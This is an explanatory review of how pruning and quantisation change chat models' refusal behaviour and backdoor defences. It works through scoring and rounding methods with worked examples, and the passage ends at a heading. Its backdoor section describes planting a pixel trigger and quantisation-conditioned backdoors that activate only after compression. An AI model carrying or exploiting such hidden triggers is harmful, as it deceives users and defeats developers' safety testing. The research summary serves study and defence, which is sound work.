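# Post-training pruning and quantisation: effects on safety alignment and backdoor defences

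## What compression, safety alignment and backdoors are

Pruning and quantisation make a trained neural network smaller. Pruning sets some weights to zero, or deletes whole neurons, attention heads or layers. Quantisation keeps the weights but stores each one with fewer bits, so that it can take only 256 values at 8 bits, or 16 at 4 bits. Engineers apply both methods to finished models, without retraining them from the start, because a smaller model needs less memory and often runs faster. The smaller model can behave differently from the original, including in how it responds to requests for help with a crime.

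People often use a compressed copy of a chat model rather than the version its developer tested. Typically the developer trains the model, tests it at full precision (32 or 16 bits per weight) and publishes the weights, which someone else then compresses and distributes. A build is a compressed copy made with one method and one set of settings. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) describes the usual build on laptops and phones as a 4-bit one, often made by a third party with a single command. People usually check that such a build is still capable, but not that it still refuses harmful requests.

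How common quantisation is depends on whether one counts downloads or models in use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) traced downloads from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Among the most downloaded models, the share of downloads going to quantised ones rose from 1.1% in 2023 to 3.8% in 2024 and 12.2% in 2025. Those figures include image and speech models as well as chat models. Red Hat, which maintains quantisation software, says in its *LLM quantization guide* (2026) that almost every large language model in production is quantised, but gives no count. Both statements could be true, because a company may download a model once and use it to serve thousands of people. Quantised models are also hard to count because Hugging Face has no single marker for them, so *Learning From the Best* (2026) had to rely on names and tags.

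Builds can reach the public with little testing. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) found no record of functional tests in the public registries examined, then ran all 305 eligible files in the official library of Ollama, a program for running models locally. Seven solved at most six of 164 programming tasks. A user would notice such a severe failure within minutes, but would be much less likely to notice that a build had stopped refusing some harmful requests if it still answered ordinary questions well.

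Customers of hosted services may not know which version of a model they are using. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that providers can cut costs and waiting times by serving a quantised variant of the model they advertise. To detect this, *Token Arena* (2026) compares a provider's outputs on 1,024 fixed prompts with those from the model developer's own service.

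### Memory, speed and cost

Mistral AI's developer documentation, *Concept Deep Dive*, calculates the memory a model needs by multiplying the number of weights by the bytes each one takes up. A byte is 8 bits, so a model with 7 billion weights takes 28 GB at 32 bits per weight, 14 GB at 16, 7 GB at 8 and 3.5 GB at 4. The 32-bit version is too large for most consumer graphics cards, while the 4-bit version fits on an ordinary laptop.

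Real quantised models need somewhat more memory, because their weights are stored in small groups, each with extra numbers for converting the stored values back to the original range. In the main formats that Kaya tested, these numbers raise a nominal 4 bits per weight to 4.5 and a nominal 8 bits to 8.5, so the 7-billion-weight model would take about 3.9 GB or 7.4 GB. The rule also leaves out the memory for the conversation itself and for intermediate results.

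For large models, the memory saved determines how much hardware an operator must buy. According to Red Hat, Llama 4 Scout, a Meta model with 109 billion weights, needs three 80 GB graphics processors at 16 bits, two at 8 bits and one at 4 bits. Smaller weights also make the model faster, because the processor has less data to fetch from its main memory for each word or word fragment it generates. In Red Hat's own benchmark of a 70-billion-weight model on two processors, moving from 16 to 8 bits raised throughput from 158 to 474 input tokens per second and cut the wait for the first token from over 30 seconds to about 4.8.

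### Weights, layers, activations and logits

Four terms recur in any account of what compression does to a model.

- A weight is a number, fixed once training ends, that sets how strongly one part of the network influences another.
- A layer is one stage of the computation, which takes in a list of numbers and passes a new list to the next stage.
- An activation is one of the numbers that a layer puts out for a particular input.
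- A logit is the raw score that the network gives to one possible output before it converts the scores into probabilities.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write the work of a single layer in a standard form:

aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

Here aᵢ₋₁ is the activations from the previous layer, wᵢ the weights, and bᵢ a set of learned offsets called biases. φ is a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. After the last layer, a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. An image classifier has one logit for each category, while a chat model has one for each token (a word or a piece of a word). The chat model builds a reply by choosing one token after another.

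Compression changes a model's weights, which changes its activations and therefore its logits, the scores it gives to possible next tokens. If two tokens had almost equal scores, a small change can reverse their order, and every later token in the reply depends on the one chosen.

### How a chat model comes to refuse

A model trained only on general text will continue a harmful request much as it would continue any other. Safety alignment is further training that makes the model decline harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. In the simplest version, supervised fine-tuning, developers pair ordinary requests with helpful answers and harmful requests with refusals. They then adjust the weights to make each token of the reply more probable given the request and the tokens before it.

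The number of refusals in the mixture can be small. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on a 2023 study by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that making refusals about 5% of the training examples is often enough to produce safe replies to around 95% of harmful prompts. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes a training set of only 160 examples: 80 harmful requests, each paired with one of eight short refusals, and 80 harmless requests with normal answers.

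*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared plain fine-tuning with fine-tuning on written reasoning that justifies each decision, and with preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two replies. The choice of method changed how the models computed refusals internally. None of the three met all the researchers' goals, one of which was refusals that do not depend on a few fragile components. If refusals do depend on a few such components, compression that damages a small part of the network could have a large effect on refusals and almost none on general ability.

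Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests, which is called false refusal or over-refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) contrasts a question about how to shoot someone with a question about where to shoot a good photo. A model that reacts to the word "shoot" will decline both. A high refusal rate alone therefore does not prove that a model is well aligned.

### How researchers measure refusal

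Researchers test refusal with a fixed list of harmful requests, such as the 520 in AdvBench, one of the most widely used. They send each request to the model, either alone or inside a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the safety training. The refusal rate is the share of requests the model declines, and the attack success rate is the share it fulfils. The two need not add up to 100%, because a reply can be incoherent or appear to comply without giving any useful help. To check for over-refusal, researchers add harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as the 250 in XSTest.

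A person or a program then has to label the replies. The method that needs the least computing power is to search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". A second option is a safety classifier, a model trained to recognise harmful text. The third is a judge model, a general chat model instructed to grade each reply.

These methods of measuring attack success can give very different results. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) applied eight of them to identical replies from two Llama models under one attack. On the 520 replies from Llama 3, one classifier put the attack success rate at 1.9%, another at 7.7%, and a human annotator at 5.0%. The first classifier's rate was low largely because it missed fake news and fake reviews, while the second's was high because it flagged refusals for mentioning bombs or weapons. The two classifiers also disagreed about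 which Llama model was more vulnerable, although the human labels showed little difference between the models.

The cutoff for counting a reply as a success can matter as much as the choice of judge. When one judge model graded replies from 1 to 5, Wan and colleagues got a success rate of 4.6% by counting grades of 3 and above, and 1.3% by counting only the top grade.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes a larger reversal. A jailbreak succeeded on 24% of attempts against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but on 64% and 36% respectively when ChatGPT was the judge.

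Studies of compression avoid part of this problem by using the same judge for the original and compressed models. The judge's errors may still fall unevenly if compression changes the length or style of the replies. Kaya found one source of such errors when testing Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, with the opening words of a compliant answer already in place. The judge model classified 21.1% of replies as harmful, compared with 38.3% under human labelling. Much of the gap seems to come from replies that hit the length limit just as they began to comply.

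A second judge model offers some protection against the first one's errors. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) used one model to label the replies of quantised builds and another to relabel 11,470 of them, and the two agreed on 89.9% of those. But two judge models can make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement with people.

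### Backdoors

Safety alignment concerns behaviour that the developer wants. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted and that appears only under a condition the attacker chose. In an ordinary backdoor, the condition is that the input contains a particular pattern, called a trigger. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally.

A common laboratory example uses a small white square. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, took a collection of small photographs in ten categories and pasted a square of 3 × 3 white pixels into the bottom right corner of 10% of the training images. They relabelled all of those images as members of one target category, then trained a classifier in the usual way. In symbols, the trigger turns an image x into

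τ(x) = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ

where m is a mask equal to 1 on the nine chosen pixels and 0 elsewhere, δ is the pattern to paste in, and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The finished classifier was right on 90.8% of clean images. When the square was present, it chose the target category 99.8% of the time. That second number is the attack success rate for a backdoor: the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's chosen output. It shares a name with the measure for jailbreaks but counts something different.

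Gu and colleagues introduced the backdoor attack as a risk to people who pay others to train a model or who download a trained one. Their backdoored handwritten-digit classifier had an error rate on clean images at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a model without the backdoor, so a buyer who checked accuracy on clean images would not notice the attack. They also trained a backdoored road-sign detector, which labelled a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. They found groups of neurons in that detector that became active only when the trigger was present.

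Later attackers made triggers harder to see. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) describes some that people cannot perceive in the image. In a chat model, the trigger can be a phrase and the hidden behaviour a harmful reply. A quantisation-conditioned backdoor is dormant at full precision and becomes active once someone quantises the model, so no test input will reveal it in the original model.

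Defences either detect backdoors or remove them. Detection methods try to determine whether a model has a backdoor, or whether a given input carries a trigger. Neural Cleanse, for example, searches for the smallest change that would make the model assign every image to a given category, and treats an unusually small change as a sign of a trigger. Removal methods, also called repair, try to disable the backdoor while keeping the model useful. Fine-Pruning deletes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean inputs, because some of them may serve only the backdoor, and then trains the model a little further.

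### Where findings conflict

Researchers disagree about whether ordinary quantisation, without an attacker, weakens refusal. Kadadekar reports quantised builds that kept their general quality but lost many of their refusals. Other audits that Kaya reviews found little change at 4 bits, or found that models refused more often. *Silent Alarm* (2026) describes effects in both directions.

Pruning methods differ in how they choose which weights to remove, and a weight that contributes little to ordinary text might still matter for refusals. For pruning too, there are reports of both weaker and stronger refusal.

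Compression might help defend against backdoors. Pruning could delete the neurons that produce the hidden behaviour if they do nothing else, and quantisation could disrupt a finely tuned attack. But an attacker's training may also make a backdoor robust enough to survive both.

The remaining dispute is whether backdoor detectors still work on a quantised model, whose weights, and perhaps activations, can take only a few values. This is a separate question from whether the backdoor is still there. Researchers have mostly developed and tested detectors on full-precision models, and a detector such as Neural Cleanse works by tracking small changes in a model's output as the input changes.

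## How pruning chooses which weights to remove

To prune a network, an engineer needs to rank its weights by how much each one contributes. The direct way is to delete one weight, measure how much the error rises, restore the weight and repeat for the next. Le Cun, Denker and Solla rejected this in *Optimal Brain Damage* as far too laborious for a network with about 2,600 adjustable weights, and current chat models have billions. Practical methods instead estimate each weight's contribution with a formula.

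### Magnitude and second derivatives

The simplest method, magnitude pruning, removes the weights closest to zero. A weight multiplies its input, so a tiny weight usually adds little to the result. Magnitude pruning takes almost no computation, but it ignores how sensitive the network's error is to each weight.

Le Cun and colleagues defined the saliency of a weight as the change in training error that results from deleting it. They estimated this from the curvature of the error. At the end of training the weights sit at a minimum, where a very small change to any of them has almost no effect. The cost of a larger change depends on how steeply the error curves upwards. A matrix called the Hessian, H, records this curvature. Its diagonal entries give the curvature for each weight alone, and the other entries describe how changes to two weights interact. If training has converged, the error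 is roughly quadratic and the interactions are negligible, the saliency of weight q is

h_qq w_q² / 2

where w_q is the weight and h_qq its diagonal entry in H. In a network for reading handwritten digits, the predicted rise in error matched the real one for about the first 800 deletions, or 30% of the adjustable weights. After that the neglected interactions began to matter. With retraining, the researchers could delete about 60% and lose almost no performance.

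Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, kept the interactions. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, also adjusts the remaining weights to make up for each deletion. It finds the change δw to the whole set of weights that brings w_q to zero while raising the error, ½ δwᵀHδw, as little as possible. The solution gives a saliency and an update:

L_q = w_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq)

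δw = −(w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) H⁻¹e_q

H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian, [H⁻¹]_qq is its diagonal entry for weight q, and e_q is a vector with a one in position q and zeros elsewhere. The method deletes the weight with the lowest saliency, applies the update, recalculates H⁻¹ and repeats.

Interactions matter, for example, when two weights have nearly the same effect. Suppose both weights equal 1, both have a curvature of 1, and their interaction entry in H is 0.9. Optimal Brain Damage gives each a saliency of 0.5. Optimal Brain Surgeon gives each a saliency of only 0.095, because its update raises the remaining weight from 1 to 1.9, which makes up for most of the deleted weight's contribution.

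Hassibi and Stork point out that magnitude pruning is equivalent to assuming that the error has the same curvature in every direction, and Optimal Brain Damage to assuming that weights do not interact. Neither assumption held in any network they examined. They tested both methods and Optimal Brain Surgeon on a nine-weight network that had learned to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1. In the case they illustrate, magnitude pruning and Optimal Brain Damage each deleted a weight the network needed, and retraining did not repair the damage. In every run, Optimal Brain Surgeon deleted a weight the network did not need.

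### Scoring the weights of a language model

The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with 7 billion weights it would have about 49 quintillion entries. Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, got around this by pruning one layer at a time. They tried to keep each layer's output close to the original on a small set of texts, the calibration data. In symbols, they minimise

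‖WX − (M ⊙ Ŵ)X‖²

where W is the layer's original weights, X the inputs that reach the layer when the model processes the calibration data, M a mask of ones and zeros, and Ŵ the adjusted weights. This error is exactly quadratic, so the Optimal Brain Surgeon formulas apply without approximation to each single deletion. The Hessian becomes XXᵀ, which depends only on the inputs and is therefore the same for every output of the layer. SparseGPT scores a weight as w_q² / [H⁻¹]_qq, leaving out the ½ because it does not affect the ranking.

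SparseGPT goes through the weight matrix from left to right in blocks of 128 columns and sets the lowest-scoring weights in each block to zero. To save computation, it adjusts only weights further to the right. Pruning a model with 175 billion weights took about four hours on one graphics processor.

Frantar and Alistarh compared SparseGPT with magnitude pruning on OPT-175B, a language model released by Meta. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model is better at predicting the next token of a text. The original model had a perplexity of 8.35. Removing half of its weights changed this to 8.21 with SparseGPT and to about 43,000 with magnitude pruning.

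Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, showed that a much simpler score works almost as well. Their method, Wanda, multiplies the magnitude of a weight by the norm of its input:

S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖₂

W_ij is the weight from input j to output i. The norm ‖X_j‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared values of input j over all calibration tokens.

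Suppose an output depends on two weights, and one must be removed. The first weight is 0.8 and its input has a norm of 0.5, so its Wanda score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The second is 0.3 and its input has a norm of 4, so its score is 1.2. Magnitude pruning removes the second weight because it is smaller, while Wanda removes the first because its score is lower. Wanda's choice changes the output less on the calibration data, by a norm of 0.4 rather than 1.2.

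Inputs this uneven are common in large language models, where a few activations are about 100 times larger than the rest. That helps explain why magnitude pruning fails on these models even though it worked well on smaller networks. When Sun and colleagues removed half of the weights in LLaMA-7B, perplexity rose from 5.68 to 17.29 with magnitude pruning, but only to 7.22 with SparseGPT and 7.26 with Wanda.

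If interactions between inputs are ignored, SparseGPT's score reduces to the square of Wanda's. Wanda leaves the surviving weights unchanged. Calculating its scores for LLaMA-7B took 0.54 seconds, compared with 203 seconds for SparseGPT. Some of Wanda's advantage over magnitude pruning comes from ranking each weight only against others that feed the same output. Magnitude pruning's perplexity fell from 17.29 to 13.41 when weights were ranked within each output instead of across the whole layer.

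### Which patterns of zeros make a model faster

Sparsity is the share of weights that are zero. Whether it makes a model faster depends on where the zeros are.

- Unstructured pruning can delete any individual weight.
- 2:4 pruning leaves at most two non-zero weights in every group of four consecutive ones.
- Structured pruning deletes whole neurons, attention heads or layers.

The same scores can work for all three patterns. For 2:4 pruning, Wanda keeps the two highest-scoring weights in each group of four, and for structured pruning an engineer can score a whole set of weights together. A stricter pattern generally reduces quality more, because it removes some useful weights and keeps some less useful ones.

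Structured pruning leaves smaller ordinary matrices, which existing hardware multiplies faster without special software. Unstructured pruning leaves matrices at their original size, with zeros scattered through them. *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that at about 50% sparsity, no earlier program for graphics processors could multiply such matrices faster than ordinary software multiplies full ones. The only sparsity pattern the processors' fastest circuits support is 2:4, and recording the positions of the non-zero weights can take as much memory as the weights themselves. Lu and colleagues wrote a program that is faster than ordinary multiplication on data-centre processors while a model generates its reply, but slower while the model processes the prompt. *Learning Structured Sparsity for Large Models* (2026) found that unstructured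 sparsity slowed a layer down when using the standard functions in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

CPUs benefit more from sparsity. *Leave it to the Specialist* (2025) reports that the throughput of LLaMA-2-7B in DeepSparse, a program for running sparse models on CPUs, rose from 4.84 for the original model to 8.79 at 50% sparsity and 12.15 at 70%.

Nvidia's graphics processors have supported the 2:4 pattern in hardware since the Ampere generation, and in theory it doubles the speed of matrix multiplication. Qin (2026), in *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?*, compared 2:4 pruning with storing the weights in fewer bits. Where the hardware supported a lower precision, using it gave a faster and more accurate model than 2:4 pruning did. Quantisation keeps an approximation of every value, while pruning deletes some of them. The 2:4 format must also store the position of each surviving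 weight, so 2:4 pruning with 8-bit values takes as much memory as quantising all the weights to 5 bits. On random, normally distributed numbers, the relative error was 36.4% for the pruned version and 5.5% for the 5-bit one.

Pruning is more useful when no lower precision is available. On an H100, a data-centre processor whose lowest practical precision is 8 bits, a retrained 2:4 model processed prompts 27% faster than an unpruned 8-bit model. However, few people seem to use 2:4 pruning. Qin reports that vLLM and LLM Compressor, two popular programs for running and compressing language models, dropped support for it in 2026 for that reason.

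### How much pruning a model can withstand

With unstructured pruning and no retraining, quality declines slowly up to about 40% sparsity, drops noticeably at 50%, and collapses between 60% and 70%. For LLaMA-7B pruned with Wanda, *AutoAssumption* (2026) reports a perplexity of 5.70 at 10% sparsity and 6.39 at 40%. At 50%, average accuracy on seven question-answering and reasoning tasks fell from 60.4% to 55.2%. In tests by Lu and colleagues, Wanda raised the perplexity of a 7-billion-weight Llama model from 5.47 to 7.79 at 50% sparsity, 15.3 at 60% and 214.9 at 70%. The size of the collapse varies with the set-up. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a perplexity of 77 for Wanda at 70% sparsity on LLaMA-2-7B, which has the same original perplexity.

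A model can tolerate more pruning if it is trained during the process. The method of Randrianantenaina and colleagues removes weights in 32 stages and trains a small share of the remaining ones after each stage. It reached a perplexity of 10.99 at 70% sparsity and 20.98 at 90%. The result at 90% is far better than Wanda's 6,477 at the same sparsity, but still almost four times the perplexity of the unpruned model.

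The 2:4 pattern does more damage than unstructured pruning at the same 50% sparsity. *S³* (2026) applied the pattern to Alibaba's Qwen3 models using SparseGPT, without retraining. Perplexity rose from 16.44 to 30.11 in the 4-billion-weight model and from 26.13 to 126.23 in the 0.6-billion-weight one. Structured pruning also damages larger models less. In *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026), 20% structured pruning lowered average task accuracy from 72.12% to 71.09% in the 32-billion-weight Qwen3 and from 65.38% to 62.99% in the 4-billion-weight one. At 50% pruning, the larger model scored 66.48%.

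Perplexity can fail to reveal serious losses. Qin tested Llama-3.1-8B on 250 school mathematics problems. At 8 bits, it solved 55.2% of them, and with 2:4 pruning and no retraining, it solved 2.8%. Qin then compared two 2:4 versions that different teams had retrained on different data, one on 1 billion tokens and the other on 13 billion. Their perplexities were almost the same, at 8.25 and 8.19, but the first solved 30.8% of the problems and the second 63.2%.

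### Why the data matter

How much a weight contributes depends on the inputs that reach it. Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon calculate curvature from the training data. SparseGPT and Wanda use calibration data, which in the original experiments was 128 passages from C4, a public collection of web text. Magnitude pruning uses no data when it deletes weights, but the size of a weight still reflects the training data.

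All these methods add up or average over examples, so they are more likely to remove weights that matter only for rare inputs. Suppose one input to a layer equals 1 on every token, while another equals 10 on one token in 10,000 and zero on the rest. Over 10,000 tokens, their norms are 100 and 10. If the weights on the two inputs are equal, Wanda scores the rare input's weight a tenth as high as the other, even though it contributes ten times as much on the one token where its input is nonzero. If the calibration data do not include that token, the weight scores zero and Wanda removes it, however large it is. SparseGPT has the same weakness because it calculates H from the same inputs.

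Frantar and Alistarh chose general web text so that pruning would not use data from their test tasks. This makes the tests fairer, but it gives no special protection to behaviour that such text rarely prompts. The weights behind refusals could be at risk, for example, because the text may contain few harmful requests.

Sun and colleagues found that Wanda needs very little calibration data. At 50% sparsity, LLaMA-7B had a perplexity of 7.66 with a single calibration passage, compared with 7.26 with the usual 128. The experiment varied the number of passages, not the kind of text, and measured only how well the model predicted Wikipedia articles, so it provides little evidence about rare behaviour.

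### Losses that average accuracy hides

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, gave early evidence that compression can harm performance mainly on a few kinds of input. They studied image classifiers, including one for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They trained 30 models for each type and level of compression to separate its effect from chance differences between training runs. They quantised some models after training and pruned others by magnitude, gradually during training. Their pruning results are therefore only indirect evidence about chat models pruned after training.

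The researchers tested whether accuracy in each category had changed by more or less than overall accuracy. They also counted the images for which the 30 compressed models' most common prediction differed from that of the 30 original models.

| Compression | Overall accuracy | Categories with a significant relative change | Images with a changed prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
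| 30% pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit weights | 76.10% | 144 | 2,193 |
| 8-bit throughout | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

At 70% sparsity, overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, but accuracy on 372 of the 1,000 categories changed by significantly more or less than the average. Some categories gained relative to the average, but the typical loss was much larger than the typical gain.

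The smallest counts in the table may be mostly noise. Hooker and colleagues used a 5% significance threshold, which would flag about 50 of 1,000 categories by chance, and they do not mention correcting for this. The 58 categories at 16 bits and the 68 at 30% sparsity are not far above that. Many of the 2,019 changed predictions at 16 bits seem to have come from training the two groups of models separately, since accuracy was almost identical to the original. Chance cannot explain the much higher counts at 70% and 90% sparsity.

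The images whose predictions changed were difficult. At 90% sparsity they made up about 10% of the test set, and the uncompressed model classified only 39.8% of them correctly. In a human study, 85 people examined 1,230 images without knowing which predictions had changed. They judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20.1% of the affected images and 8.9% of the others. They also judged that 43.6% of the affected images required a choice between very similar categories, such as two kinds of crab, compared with 8.9% of the others. Some of the apparent damage was therefore on images with no clear right answer.

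Pruning also made the classifiers less accurate on distorted photographs, and the size of the drop depended heavily on the type of distortion. With 90% of the weights removed, accuracy fell from 69.5% to 64.1% on images with altered brightness and from 42.2% to 25.3% on images with impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels.

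## How rounding weights to 8 or 4 bits changes a model

Unlike pruning, quantisation changes nearly every weight, but usually by only a small amount.

### The rounding formula

The most common method, according to Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, is symmetric rounding. The software takes a set of weights, finds the largest absolute value among them, and spaces the permitted values evenly on both sides of zero:

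s = max|w| / (2^(b−1) − 1)

q = round(w / s)

ŵ = s · q

Here b is the number of bits, s is the step (the distance between neighbouring permitted values), q is the whole number stored in the file, and ŵ is the rounded weight the model uses. At 8 bits q ranges from −127 to 127, and at 4 bits from −7 to 7. Suppose the largest weight in a set is 1.27 and another weight is 0.3347.

| | 8 bits | 4 bits |
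|---|---|---|
| Step, s | 1.27 / 127 = 0.01 | 1.27 / 7 ≈ 0.181 |
| 0.3347 / s | 33.47 | 1.84 |
| Stored number, q | 33 | 2 |
| Weight used, ŵ | 0.33 | 0.363 |
| Rounding error | 0.0047 | 0.028 |
| Largest possible error, s / 2 | 0.005 | 0.091 |

The error is at most half a step because every number is within half a step of the nearest multiple of s. In this example, 4-bit rounding turns every weight with magnitude below 0.091 into zero, as pruning would. At 8 bits, every weight between 0.325 and 0.335 becomes 0.33, so many different original weights end up with the same value.

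*Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) gives the standard approximation for the typical error. If errors are spread evenly between −s/2 and s/2, they average zero and have a variance of s²/12. Each extra bit roughly halves the step s, which cuts the variance to about a quarter. In the example, going from 8 bits to 4 makes the step 18 times as large and the variance about 330 times as large.

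When all the numbers in a set are positive, symmetric rounding leaves half of its permitted values unused. Asymmetric rounding avoids this by storing an offset as well as a step, so the permitted values run from the smallest number in the set to the largest.

### Outliers and shared steps

If the largest weight in the example were 12.7 instead of 1.27, both steps would be ten times as large. The weight of 0.3347 would round to 0.3 at 8 bits and to zero at 4 bits. A single outlier therefore makes the rounding coarser for every weight that shares its step.

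Engineers limit the damage from outliers by giving smaller sets of weights their own step sizes. Per-channel quantisation uses one step size for all the weights that feed a given output. Group quantisation uses one for every, say, 32 or 128 consecutive weights. Smaller groups confine an outlier's effect to fewer weights but take more storage. Storing each step size in 16 bits adds half a bit per weight in groups of 32 and an eighth of a bit in groups of 128.

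### Weights, activations and the key-value cache

Many 4-bit models quantise only the weights and keep the activations at 16 bits. The processor converts the weights back to 16 bits just before multiplying, so these models run faster only because the processor fetches less data. Quantising the activations too lets the processor multiply at low precision. The weight-only setting is called W4A16 (4-bit weights, 16-bit activations), and W8A8 is an example of quantising both.

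Activations are harder to quantise than weights because they change with every input and contain larger outliers. In models with about 6.7 billion weights, Dettmers and colleagues found around 150,000 outliers in a single long input, all in six positions of the activation lists. Setting these outliers to zero raised perplexity by 600–1,000%, compared with about 0.1% for the same number of randomly chosen values.

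Nearly every token has outliers in the same positions, so giving each token its own step does not solve the problem. LLM.int8() instead does the multiplications for those positions at 16 bits and the other 99.9% at 8 bits. A model with 13 billion weights had a perplexity of 12.45 before quantisation. Quantising weights and activations to 8 bits raised it to 19.08 with one step per matrix and to 16.48 with separate steps for each token and each output. Keeping the outliers at 16 bits returned it to 12.45.

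A third target is the key-value cache, where a chat model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. The cache grows with the conversation. For a 175-billion-weight model, *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) gives its size as about 9 GB for 2,048 tokens, compared with 63 GB for the weights at 3 bits. *ReQAT* (2026) describes settings that store weights, activations and cache all at 4 bits. An error in a cache entry can affect many later tokens, because the model rereads the entry each time it generates a token.

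### GPTQ, AWQ and GGUF

The simplest way to quantise a model is to round each weight to the nearest permitted value. GPTQ improves on this by adjusting the remaining weights after each rounding to make up for the error. It has the same goal as SparseGPT and uses almost the same update as Optimal Brain Surgeon:

δ = −((w_q − quant(w_q)) / [H⁻¹]_qq) · H⁻¹e_q

GPTQ compensates for rounding a weight w_q with the same formula used to compensate for pruning it, except that the rounding error, w_q − quant(w_q), replaces the whole weight w_q. Pruning is the special case in which the rounded value is always zero. Suppose two weights each have a curvature of 1, and the interaction between them is 0.9. If rounding raises one by 0.1, GPTQ lowers the other by 0.09 before rounding it, which removes 81% of the added error. Because GPTQ may move a weight before rounding it, the weight can end up more than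 half a rounding step from its original value.

Frantar and colleagues tested GPTQ on OPT-175B, which had a perplexity of 8.34 at 16 bits. At 4 bits, plain rounding raised the perplexity to 10.54, while GPTQ raised it to 8.37. At 3 bits, plain rounding made the model unusable, with a perplexity of about 7,300, while GPTQ reached 8.68.

AWQ is based on the observation that a few input channels matter far more than the rest, and that large activations identify them better than large weights do. In *AWQ*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) rounded OPT-6.7B to 3 bits, which raised its perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54. Keeping 1% of channels at 16 bits lowered perplexity to 11.39 when they chose the channels by activation size, but only to 22.37 when they chose by weight size.

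Mixing 16-bit and 3-bit channels is awkward for hardware, so AWQ scales the important channels instead. It multiplies their weights by a factor before rounding and divides their inputs by the same factor, which would leave the output unchanged if there were no rounding. With a factor of 2, the largest possible error in the 4-bit example falls from 0.091 to 0.045, as long as the doubled weight does not become the largest in its group. A factor that is too high enlarges the rounding step for the other weights in the group. In OPT-6.7B, scaling the top 1% of channels by 2 gave a perplexity of 11.92, and scaling them by 4 gave 12.36. The full method, which searches for the best factors, reached 11.39.

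GPTQ and AWQ both use general text as calibration data, as SparseGPT and Wanda do, so the choice of text could affect rare behaviour here too. Lin and colleagues argue that AWQ depends less on that choice because it uses only the average size of each channel's activations, whereas GPTQ fits the weights more closely to the calibration data.

GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. Its newer formats, the k-quants, divide the weights into blocks of 256 and each block into smaller groups. Each group has its own step, which is also stored in few bits. Some k-quants give more bits to certain parts of the model, and the letters S, M and L mark small, medium and large versions, so a format's name is only a rough guide to its precision. Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit choice, uses about 4.9 bits per weight, judging by the file sizes Kurt reports. Kurt made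 these builds with the basic command, which takes no calibration data.

### Four-bit floating-point formats

Newer processors from Nvidia and AMD can multiply 4-bit floating-point numbers directly. The permitted values are 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6, multiplied by a scale shared by a block of weights. These values are closer together near zero, where most weights are.

The two main formats, MXFP4 and NVFP4, store scales differently. In MXFP4, 32 values share a scale that must be a power of two, which comes to 4.25 bits per value (*CertiSum*, 2026). In NVFP4, 16 values share an 8-bit scale that can be adjusted more finely, and a further scale applies to the whole matrix.

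In the earlier example, where the block's largest weight is 1.27, the usual MXFP4 rule gives a scale of 0.25, so 0.3347 becomes 0.375 and 1.27 becomes 1.5. NVFP4 can use a scale close to 1.27 / 6 ≈ 0.212, which keeps the largest weight almost exact and turns 0.3347 into about 0.318. The MXFP4 rule can also cut off large values. If the largest weight were 1.9, the scale would still be 0.25, and the weight would become 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, the largest value the format can represent at that scale.

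Frumkin, Khodamoradi and colleagues (2026), in *MXFP4 for LLM Inference*, tested a slightly changed version of that rule that picks the next larger scale when the largest value would otherwise be far out of range. The change improved accuracy in 67% of the set-ups with 4-bit weights and activations. They also tried rotation, which mixes the activations to spread each outlier over many positions and builds the reverse operation into the weights. Rotation helped MXFP4 considerably but on average did not help NVFP4. Across six models, neither format was always better, and the choice of method affected accuracy as much as the choice of format. A result for "4-bit quantisation" is therefore weak evidence about a particular build unless the format and method are given.

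### Quantisation during training

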